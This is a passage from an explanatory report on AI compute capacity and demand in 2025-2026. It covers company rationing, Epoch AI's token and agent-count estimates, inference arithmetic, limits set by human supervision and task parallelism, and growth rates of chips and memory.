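Heim combines the two explanations in the Scientific American interview, blaming flat fees for the rate limits and limited physical supply for the shortage. Chip manufacturers cannot afford to expand without customers lined up, and makers of memory and gas turbines face a similar problem. Heim expects AI to stay "somewhat compute-constrained" and higher prices to eventually determine who gets the chips. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gave more use for the money than Claude Code, and when asked whether that could last, Heim said that OpenAI simply had more compute. The amount of use a company can include in a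 subscription therefore depends partly on how many chips it has.

### Who went without, and whether total use fell

Most of the visible rationing affected individual subscribers, especially programmers who ran agents during American working hours. For about two months, new customers could not sign up for Copilot's Student, Pro or Pro+ plans and could only use the free version. Smaller companies that wanted to rent GPUs often found none.

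Large customers fared better, but outages affected everyone, and Tech Brew reports that they drove some business clients to competitors. The AI companies' own staff seem to have had plenty of compute. In October, weeks after OpenAI paused sales of its most expensive plan, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside developers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

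Total use kept growing through the shortage. Codex reached 4 million weekly developers in the spring, and GitHub reported record numbers of code changes in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter increase, so use probably grew somewhat faster than revenue.

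Growth was therefore fastest around the time of the worst rationing, and it slowed after Anthropic had rented more chips. If chips had been the only limit, growth would more likely have sped up at that point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weaker third quarter on disappointing models and strong competition from Astra, and mentions claims that people use AI less in summer. Some of the customers Anthropic could now have served had probably gone to OpenAI, which soon had more demand than it could meet.

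## How many tokens the world's AI chips can produce: Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate

Individual companies ran out of chips in 2025 and 2026, but whether chips hold back AI use as a whole depends on how many tokens all the world's chips could produce together and how much of that capacity the world already uses. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates both. It appeared in a series of informal pieces that Epoch AI says represent only their authors' views.

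### The model, the chips and the requests

The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the model it runs, and the leading companies keep their models' designs secret. Epoch AI therefore chose Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Its developer, Moonshot, has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. At the time, Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any open model on Epoch's index of benchmark results. It scored about as well as GPT-5 had in August 2025, and 8 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

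Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the model. This saves a lot of arithmetic but much less memory traffic, because hundreds of users' tokens together need nearly every part.

The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which work in racks of 72. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or 3.4 million chips. Together they had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the chips. A GB300 rack can do 50% more operations per second but reads its memory at the same speed.

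Epoch assumed that all of these racks served only Kimi K2.6. It modelled requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens, each followed by 1,000 output tokens. The shortest represents general use, and the other two represent agents. Epoch also required that each user receive at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Moonshot's own service. Without a minimum, a provider could serve more users at once by generating tokens more slowly for each of them.

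### Reading the input and writing the output

Inference has two stages, prefill (reading the input) and decode (writing the output). In each stage, the rack does arithmetic and moves data from memory. These can happen at the same time, so Epoch counted only the time of the slower one.

In prefill, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. For 32 billion active parameters and 8,000 tokens, that makes 512 trillion operations, which a GB200 rack can do in about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack must also read all the model's parameters from memory. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read, however many users the rack is serving. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds while the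 memory traffic still takes only about 1, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

In decode, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes again for every token, which takes about 868 milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer. Each user's stored record (the KV cache) is around 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, and reading it adds another 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic also takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user. With 100 users, memory traffic therefore takes over 900 milliseconds and arithmetic only 50, so memory speed limits decode.

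### Why serving many users at once helps

Because a batch of users shares the 868 milliseconds of parameter reads, a rack's output rises with the size of the batch. A provider can raise it further by overlapping the two stages. While the rack reads memory to write one batch of answers, its arithmetic units have little to do, and the provider can use them to read the inputs of the next batch. Engineers call this chunked prefill. The time for a full batch is then:

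**batch time = the larger of (1.5 ms × users, 869 ms + 0.5 ms × users)**

The first quantity is all the arithmetic, 1 millisecond per user for reading and 0.5 for writing. The second is all the memory traffic. Applying the formula to batches of different sizes gives these results:

| Users in the batch | Batch time | Output of the rack, tokens per second | Speed for each user, tokens per second |
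|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 447,000 | 890 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Adding users makes better use of the memory traffic until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, and more users only slow everyone down. Without the overlap, a batch of 870 would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

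Providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the large model's parameters. Epoch found that this roughly triples the speed of decode for a given batch, but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times because it doesn't speed up prefill. Speculative decoding can't help once arithmetic is the limit, so its main effect on the ceiling is to let a rack reach full output with fewer users.

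In practice, some of the attention work cannot overlap with the rest. Accounting for this, Epoch AI estimated that a GB200 rack could theoretically produce about 610,000 tokens per second (640,000 in another passage), and that all 48,000 racks together could produce 36 billion per second.

### From theory to measured speeds

Real racks lose time in ways the formula leaves out, such as passing data between chips and waiting for software. Epoch estimated these losses by fitting them to the speeds measured in 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version that appears to have the same architecture. The data came from InferenceX, a public database of speed tests run by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

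These losses reduced the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce 10.8 billion tokens per second. The GB300 racks would produce the rest of the total, which rounds to 20 billion.

The correction is uncertain, even though it is based on 111 tests. The uncorrected formula overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average. It was more accurate in the tests with the highest output, which most resemble a busy data centre, but even the largest of these tests ran on systems much smaller than a full rack. The 400,000 figure is therefore an extrapolation from smaller machines. Epoch considered the fitted losses plausible, though it had expected the chips to get closer to their rated memory speed.

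### What long inputs do to the ceiling

The ceiling falls from 20 billion output tokens per second to 6 billion for requests with 25,000 input tokens, and to 500 million for requests with 128,000. Divided equally among everyone on Earth, the highest figure would be about 7 million tokens per person per month, and the lowest would be 150,000, or about 110,000 words, the length of a long novel.

Most of this fortyfold fall comes from counting only output tokens. For every 1,000 tokens of output, a short request has 9,000 tokens in total and the longest has 129,000, about 14 times as many. If input tokens are included, the racks can process about 180 billion tokens per second in short requests and 65 billion in the longest. The total for the longest requests is therefore still more than a third of the total for short ones, but nearly all of it is input.

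The remaining factor of almost three comes from attention. Each token must take account of everything before it, so a sixteenfold longer input requires about 256 times as much attention arithmetic, while the rest of the arithmetic grows only sixteenfold. At 25,000 input tokens, a rack's arithmetic units are therefore fully busy with about 130 users instead of 870.

This calculation treats each request as new, which suits a person pasting in a long document better than an agent, whose provider can keep a record of earlier text between steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips on 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code. In its tests with one large open model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Under good conditions, more than 95% of the input could come from stored records. That would leave about 4,400 new input tokens, or 11 for each output token,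 which is close to the 8 in Epoch's short request.

The 500 million figure is therefore probably too low for coding agents, perhaps by several times. Memory limits the gain, because the records take up so much of it. Quilici and colleagues found that a server with eight B300 chips could hold records of about 43 million tokens in its fast memory, while one with eight B200 chips could hold 22 million. Under a heavy load, the B200 server had records of only 73% of the input in fast memory and fetched nearly 20% from slower memory. The sessions also came from SemiAnalysis's staff, who may use agents more heavily than most programmers.

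Epoch AI describes long software-engineering requests as especially limited by memory, although in its own formula longer inputs make arithmetic the limit sooner. Stored records may also explain this apparent contradiction. Arithmetic is the bottleneck the first time a model processes a long input, and memory becomes the bottleneck when the model returns to the same text many times.

### How much of the capacity people use

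No one publishes a count of all the tokens that AI models process, so Epoch relied on a few indirect measures, which differ in what they include.

Google reports the largest token count of any single company. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in May that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion per second. That figure very likely includes input tokens. If Google's requests have eight input tokens for each output token, its output is about 130 million tokens per second, less than 1% of the 20 billion ceiling. Epoch concluded that the Nvidia racks could serve all of Google's users even if every search summary came from a trillion-parameter model.

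Epoch cited an estimate by the technology research firm Exponential View that put the worldwide total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. The firm's later report put it at over 30 quadrillion a month in mid-2026, or more than 11 billion per second, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. As a rough check, *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) reported that use in China alone exceeded 140 trillion tokens a day by July. This is about 1.6 billion per second, more than Google's figure for May.

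Epoch wrote that the racks could serve all 5 billion tokens per second, at least with short and medium inputs. It seems to have compared a count that includes input with ceilings that count only output. Converting the ceilings to the same basis leaves much more room:

| Input tokens per request | Ceiling, output only | Ceiling, input and output | Share used at 5 billion per second | Share used at 11 billion per second |
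|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% | 6% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 160 billion | 3% | 7% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 8% | 17% |

On these figures, the world used less than a fifth of the ceiling, even if every request had the longest input. If the counts include input from stored records, as they probably do, the true shares are even lower.

But these counts include only tokens that providers actually served, so they miss any demand above capacity. To estimate how many tokens people might want, Epoch looked at companies where programmers use AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which would be about 1 million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens per output token. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude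 Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

Epoch then applied these rates to the world's programmers. There are about 30 million of them, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If all 14 million daily users used AI at the same rate as those at Meta, they would need around 200 million output tokens per second. If they all spent Apple's full allowance on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion. These figures exclude input, so they are comparable to the output-only ceilings. Programmers would need between 3% and two-thirds of the 6 billion tokens per second available for medium-length requests.

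Epoch added that the racks would struggle to meet this demand if the requests had 128,000 input tokens, but that is true only near the top of the range. Both ends of the range assume 25 input tokens per output token, and with longer inputs the same total use, or the same $300, would include less output. A rough conversion lowers the range to between 30 million and 1.1 billion output tokens per second, while the racks could produce at most 500 million. Demand would therefore be between about 6% of what the racks could produce and about twice that amount.

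The top of the range is also unlikely at current prices. Apple's $300 was a spending limit, and most engineers may spend far less. Meta's use is exceptional: SemiAnalysis estimates that it spends around $50,000 or more a year per employee at list prices. If employers spent that much on each of the 14 million programmers, the total would be about $700 billion a year, while generative AI revenue was running at about $175 billion a year, according to Business Engineer. Employers would probably stop paying for use at Meta's level well before it took up all the chips' capacity.

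Cheaper tokens would change that. Exponential View found that when prices fall by 10%, people use 12% to 18% more tokens, so they spend more overall. Because demand for AI grows as prices fall, added capacity won't necessarily exceed it.

### How fast use is growing

Epoch AI wrote that Google's token count and Exponential View's worldwide count had both been growing about tenfold a year. Google's own figures show slower growth between May 2025 and May 2026, when its monthly total rose about sevenfold, from 480 trillion tokens to 3.2 quadrillion. The total had grown about fiftyfold the year before, from a much smaller base.

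Developers' use of Google's models through its API has grown more slowly than the total. It went from 7 billion tokens a minute in the autumn of 2025 (Google, 2025) to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to the company's quarterly results (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about a 4.6-fold increase. Use rose 40% in the last quarter, and at that pace it would grow about fourfold in a year.

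Other counts have risen faster. Exponential View put worldwide growth at 14-fold in the year to mid-2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to over 300 models. It handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, 20 times its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers choose a model for each request and have been moving to cheaper ones, so its growth may be a poor guide to the wider market.

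Tenfold growth per year is a reasonable middle estimate, with the broader counts ranging from about fourfold to fourteenfold. All of these rates are higher than Epoch's estimate for capacity growth, which is a little more than threefold per year.

Tokens differ in how much computation they need, so a tenfold rise in tokens doesn't mean a tenfold rise in computation. According to Business Engineer, total tokens grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 but output tokens grew only 30-fold, because input and hidden reasoning grew faster. An input token needs very little computation if the model has a stored record of it, while a reasoning token needs as much as any other output token. Some of the growth came from small models, which need far less computation per token. Google's API handled 19 billion tokens a minute in May, about a quarter of the company's total. The rest came mostly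 from Google's own products, where many requests are presumably short searches that a small model can answer.

### Larger models, other chips and research

Epoch's ceiling assumes that every rack runs the same model all the time, and that this model takes fairly little compute to run. This partly explains how Anthropic, GitHub and others could be rationing AI in the spring of 2026 while the world was using less than a fifth of its estimated capacity.

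The leading closed models are probably several times more expensive to run than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 is priced at 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then take nearly four times as much computing power per token. Comparing model sizes gives a similar answer. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, an open model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are about the same size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Total parameter count is only a rough guide to cost, because the number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more. Attention design also affects cost. Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored records to reduce memory traffic, and closed models may do this better or worse.

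The estimate also leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, including Google's TPUs and older Nvidia chips. If those chips produced as many tokens per unit of computing power as the chips Epoch included, the ceiling would be 2.5 times as high. It would be only about 25% higher than Epoch's if companies also used half of all their chips for training and research. Many of the omitted chips, especially the older ones, are probably less efficient.

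Chips are also partly idle at night, and some racks Nvidia had sold by December may not have been running yet. If average output is half of the maximum, the ceiling halves again.

Together, these corrections cut the ceiling to about a sixth of its earlier value. It would be around 30 billion input and output tokens per second if all requests were short, and 11 billion if they were all the longest, with 128,000 input tokens each. Estimated worldwide use is 5 billion to 11 billion tokens per second, which would be between a sixth and a third of the ceiling for short requests and between half and all of it for the longest.

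Both extremes are unrealistic. Much of the world's use is short requests to small models, and agents avoid a lot of work by reusing stored records. Chips delivered during 2026 also raised the ceiling. But coding agents combine the largest models with the longest inputs, and most of them run during working hours. Companies that mainly serve those agents could therefore run out of chips while the world still had the capacity for many more searches and short chats.

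## How many AI agents the chips could run, and how that compares with human pace

Agents use chips so heavily that capacity is often easier to picture as a number of agents than as a number of tokens. Every such count rests on the same division:

**number of agents = available computing power ÷ computing power per agent**

Estimates of how many agents the chips could run vary with whether they count one company's computing power or the whole world's, and in which year. They also vary with the computing power each agent needs, which depends on the model, how fast it has to work and what counts as one agent. These differences can put two estimates more than a thousand times apart even when both are based on the same assumptions about the chips.

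In October 2026, Epoch AI published an especially large count of the AI agents that chips could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the study, which covers the AI chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. The study counts concurrent agents, each defined as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

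### From memory shipments to agents

Li started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. Li used these projections to calculate how many chips manufacturers could produce, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiplied the result by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.

A chip can run more agents when each one runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that measures how many agents a system can sustain at a set speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent.

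The stored record of each agent's context also takes up memory. In the coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, one in ten had more than 272,000, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. By Quilici and colleagues' figures for B300 chips, each chip's fast memory could hold the records of about 60 agents with 88,000 tokens of context each, or about 20 with 272,000 each. The number of agents a chip can run may be lower, because it must also generate tokens fast enough for all of them.

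Li and Bye give most of their results in working hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees (168 ÷ 40). They estimate that the chips, running the most capable models, could supply the weekly hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by 4.2 gives 33 million to 167 million agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly the same range, about 30 million to 170 million.

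Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of that range, with 30 million to 60 million agents. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time people, roughly the world's population. The choice of model changes the count by a factor of 11 to about 60. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

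These totals assume that every chip runs agents day and night. If only a fifth of the computing power were used this way, it would run 6 million to 34 million agents on the most capable models, and they would work as many hours as roughly 25 million to 140 million employees. Many of the chips don't exist yet, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay their use.

### Why other counts are lower

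A year earlier, Epoch AI had counted workdays instead of sessions, and only for OpenAI. It estimated OpenAI's output at a median of 19 trillion tokens a day and divided this by the number of tokens equivalent to one day of human work.

It estimated that number in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, OpenAI's output equalled the work of 80 million people. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for hour-long software tasks. A full day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

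Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In the article's abstract, it instead writes of "tens of millions of digital workers" and limits the claim to a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers. That method does not account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a task.

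*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the whole world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital employees. Each writes code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so together they would match 68 million to 680 million people at that work. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers is for OpenAI alone, which used about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so it would scale up to about 70 million workers worldwide. The two estimates are compatible, but both are so wide that their agreement is weak confirmation.

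Speed has a similar effect in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the development of superintelligent AI. It projects that a leading company could run about 1 million copies of such an AI at the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million people. This forecast depends on large efficiency gains, while Epoch AI's 2026 study uses models that already exist.

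### A billion people chatting

These counts don't directly show whether human pace or the supply of chips limits AI use, but calculating how many tokens people would need if they wrote every request themselves would help.

Suppose a billion people each send 20 requests a day. That is 20 billion requests a day, five times Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, they would need 20 trillion output tokens a day, or about 230 million per second. The Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate could produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, so a billion people would use about 1% of their capacity.

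An agent left running at 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's estimate, would generate about 3 million tokens a day, the same as 150 of these chat users combined. If each of the billion people kept one agent running, the agents would generate 35 billion tokens per second. The racks could produce only 6 billion tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, a typical length for agents.

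The table compares several kinds of use with the capacity for requests of the relevant length:

| Use | Output tokens per second | Capacity, output tokens per second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people, 20 chat requests a day | 230 million | 20 billion | 1% |
| 8 billion people, 20 chat requests a day | 1.9 billion | 20 billion | 9% |
| 1 billion people reading answers for eight hours a day | 2.8 billion | 20 billion | 14% |
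| 14 million programmers, 2 agents each | 1 billion | 6 billion | 16% |
| 14 million programmers, 12 agents each | 5.9 billion | 6 billion | 98% |
| 1 billion people, 1 agent each | 35 billion | 6 billion | 580% |

The third row is based on an assumed reading speed of 380 words a minute, the speed Epoch AI used for thought. Even a billion people reading all day could not read text as fast as the racks could generate it. The figure of 14 million programmers is Epoch AI's estimate of how many use AI every day.

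Some of the assumptions understate the capacity that chat could need. Answers often include hidden reasoning, and if each took 4,000 tokens, a billion users would need about 5% of the capacity. As the previous section calculated, larger models, research and idle hours could also cut the usable capacity to about a sixth, and ordinary 1,000-token answers would then take up 7% of it. Human pace is still the tighter limit in both cases. Capacity would become the tighter limit only under an extreme combination of assumptions. If all 8 billion people received 20 answers of 4,000 tokens each, they would need more than twice the reduced capacity.

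The calculation covers only text and averages use over the day and across companies, so one company could still run short temporarily, as OpenAI did during the surge in image generation in March 2025.

The figures for agents are less certain. An agent generates no tokens while it waits for a program to finish, so if agents spent half their time waiting, the chips could serve roughly twice as many. Longer contexts would lower the number. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the racks could serve only about 14 million agents at 35 tokens per second, although reusing stored records could increase this severalfold.

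Agents already use more tokens than people on at least one service, OpenRouter. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, so their share of the computing was probably smaller than their share of the tokens.

### How many agents one person can supervise

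People also limit agent use, since someone usually has to assign the work and check it. If every hour of an agent's work takes half an hour of a person's attention, that person can keep only two agents busy. The 14 million programmers would then use 16% of the capacity, so human pace would still limit agent use before the chips did.

If each hour of an agent's work takes only five minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep 12 agents going. The same programmers would then need almost all the output the racks could produce for medium-length requests. If checking took any less time, the chips would be a tighter limit than the programmers' attention.

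Current use is below this level, even at companies that use AI heavily. Epoch AI estimates that Meta uses 1 million output tokens a day per employee, a third of what one agent running nonstop would produce. Some Apple engineers have a daily limit of $300, which would pay for about two to eight such agents, depending on the model.

Agents may be starting to need less human attention. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, thinks AI systems have learned to organise work themselves. Mollick had expected people to have to decide how to delegate work to agents and organise them. A person can now assign one large task to a group of agents, which removes much of the need for supervision. Someone still has to judge the result, unless people accept it without checking.

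### Hours of running and hours of work

The comparison with employees counts how long agents run, but an hour of running can be worth much more or less than an hour of human work. At 35 tokens per second, an agent generates 126,000 tokens in an hour. Based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks, that would replace about 8 to 75 minutes of a programmer's time. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and many chips can run them faster.

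Agents have less of an advantage when they use software designed for people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* reports that the best agent in March 2026 completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and steps took longer as a task went on. The estimate therefore treats a digital employee as no faster than a person at work that involves a lot of clicking through menus.

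The quality of agents' work also varies, as Li and Bye acknowledge. A person may need an hour to correct a wrong answer that an agent produced in ten minutes, and the agent can't do some tasks however long it runs. This makes DeepSeek V4 Pro's count especially hard to interpret, because a cheaper model provides far more hours but may take several attempts at a task that a top model finishes in one, or never finish it.

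An agent that repeatedly fails uses as much chip capacity as one that succeeds, so low quality makes the agents less valuable without increasing the number the chips can run.

### When the work does not divide

A million agents are also less useful if they have to wait for each other. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a graph of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a task has 100 equally long steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20. Even with unlimited agents, the task takes as long as those 20 steps, so on average there is work for only five agents at a time.

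Experiments with teams of language models fit this picture. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the benefit of adding models follows the classical laws of distributed computing, which depend on the structure of the task. The best known of these is Amdahl's law:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

Here *s* is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and *n* is the number of agents. If a tenth of a project is sequential, 10 agents finish it about 5 times as fast as one agent, and 100 agents about 9 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, however many agents work on the project.

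Coordination costs can make the returns lower still. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that using 10 times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. If that pattern continued, a thousand times as many agents would match one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens. But a group of four agents, which needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent, could in theory finish in half the time.

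In this example, dividing the work doubled the load on the chips. Poor returns to adding agents could therefore make a shortage worse if customers will pay for speed. Otherwise, they will use fewer agents and leave more capacity for others.

Research may be particularly hard to divide among agents. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories produce twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one would have. Experiments also take time, and later ones often depend on earlier results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) is likewise sceptical that running many agents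 in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. Coordination methods are also improving. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had older and newer groups of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. This was the company's own experiment on one well-defined program, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended research.

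These limits matter most when many agents work on one project. A hundred million agents could do a hundred million separate jobs, such as checking different companies' invoices, without waiting for each other. So the difficulty of dividing work is a much stronger objection to forecasts of extremely fast research than to the idea that agents could use all the world's chips.

### Whether anyone would pay for them

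Customers' budgets may limit the number of agents before chip capacity does. At the prices Epoch AI used in its figures for Apple, an agent producing 35 tokens per second around the clock would cost about $36 a day with Kimi K2.6 and $180 a day with Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer running 12 such agents on Opus would spend over $2,000 a day. Few employers would pay that unless the agents did the work of several people.

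Li and Bye tested their estimate against the industry's revenue. They assumed that 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers at current API prices, which would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue continues to grow fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At the same prices, that would pay for 4% to 8% of the computing power.

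The upper ends of the revenue range and the range for Claude Fable 5 agents are each about twice the lower ends. If the two ranges correspond, each agent running nonstop for customers would bring in around $430,000 a year, or $50 an hour. Epoch AI put the cost of a software engineer at $50 to $100 an hour in October 2025. At $50 an hour, an agent would have to do at least as much in an hour as a person for many customers to save money by using it.

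Prices are unlikely to stay where they are. Stewart reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. People would find many more uses for cheaper agents, and after past price cuts they bought so many more tokens that their total spending rose. But if prices fall because models need less computing power, the same chips can also run more agents, and the industry has to find work for those too.

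Actual use is still far below capacity. China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, according to a report covered in TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). The 2030 forecast is higher than Epoch AI's top estimate of how many agents all the chips made through 2027 could run using the most capable models, but an active agent may run for only a few minutes a day, and many will use cheaper models. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to use the new chips or whether there will be a glut of agents. In a glut, the number of agents at work would depend on what customers would pay, and adding more chips would raise it only if prices fell.

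## How fast capacity is growing: chips, memory, power and efficiency

Whether the industry ends up with idle chips or too few depends on how fast capacity grows compared with demand. Published growth rates for capacity range from about 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
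| Computing power of the whole stock of chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Tokens the chips could produce with one fixed model | 3.4-fold | trend as of May 2026 |
| Work the chips could do for agents | 4.6-fold | one year, to autumn 2026 |

### Sales, stock and tokens

The lowest growth rate is for sales. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Stewart mentions signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

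Sales of computing power grow both because manufacturers make more chips and because the chips improve. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. All the Nvidia and Google chips that Epoch AI lists for 2023 total about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

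The stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales, and it roughly tripled in 2025. It could outpace sales because it started so small. Suppose a company sells 1 unit of computing power in its first year, and its annual sales then grow 2.5-fold every year. The total it has sold grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth, and growth keeps slowing towards 2.5-fold. The world's stock seems to be following a similar path. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the latest annual growth in raw computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

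Epoch AI estimated the growth in tokens from two trends. The chips' total arithmetic speed had been growing 3.4-fold a year, and their total memory bandwidth, the speed at which they can read memory, 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower trend limits growth. Work limited by memory could grow up to 4.1-fold a year for a while, but Epoch found little difference when it modelled short and long requests separately, so it used 3.4-fold for both. If arithmetic speed is now growing only 2.6-fold a year, 3.4-fold is too high for any work limited by arithmetic.

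### Why agent capacity grew faster than arithmetic

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 as one H100 in its sales figures, even though the H200 has 76% more memory. An operator who replaced every H100 with an H200 could run more agents without changing the total in H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to correct this. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic speed. Suppose a batch of answers takes a chip 1 second of arithmetic and 3 seconds of reading memory, and the chip does both at once, so the batch takes 3 seconds. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and three times the memory speed finishes it in 1 second, so output triples while H100-equivalents only double.

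Communication between chips matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip and have to be spread over many, which exchange results for every token. In Epoch AI's May estimate, the chips reached only 30% of their rated memory speed, partly because of the time these exchanges took. In Artificial Analysis's measurements, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run far more agents per megawatt than Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and full racks of linked chips had a clear advantage.

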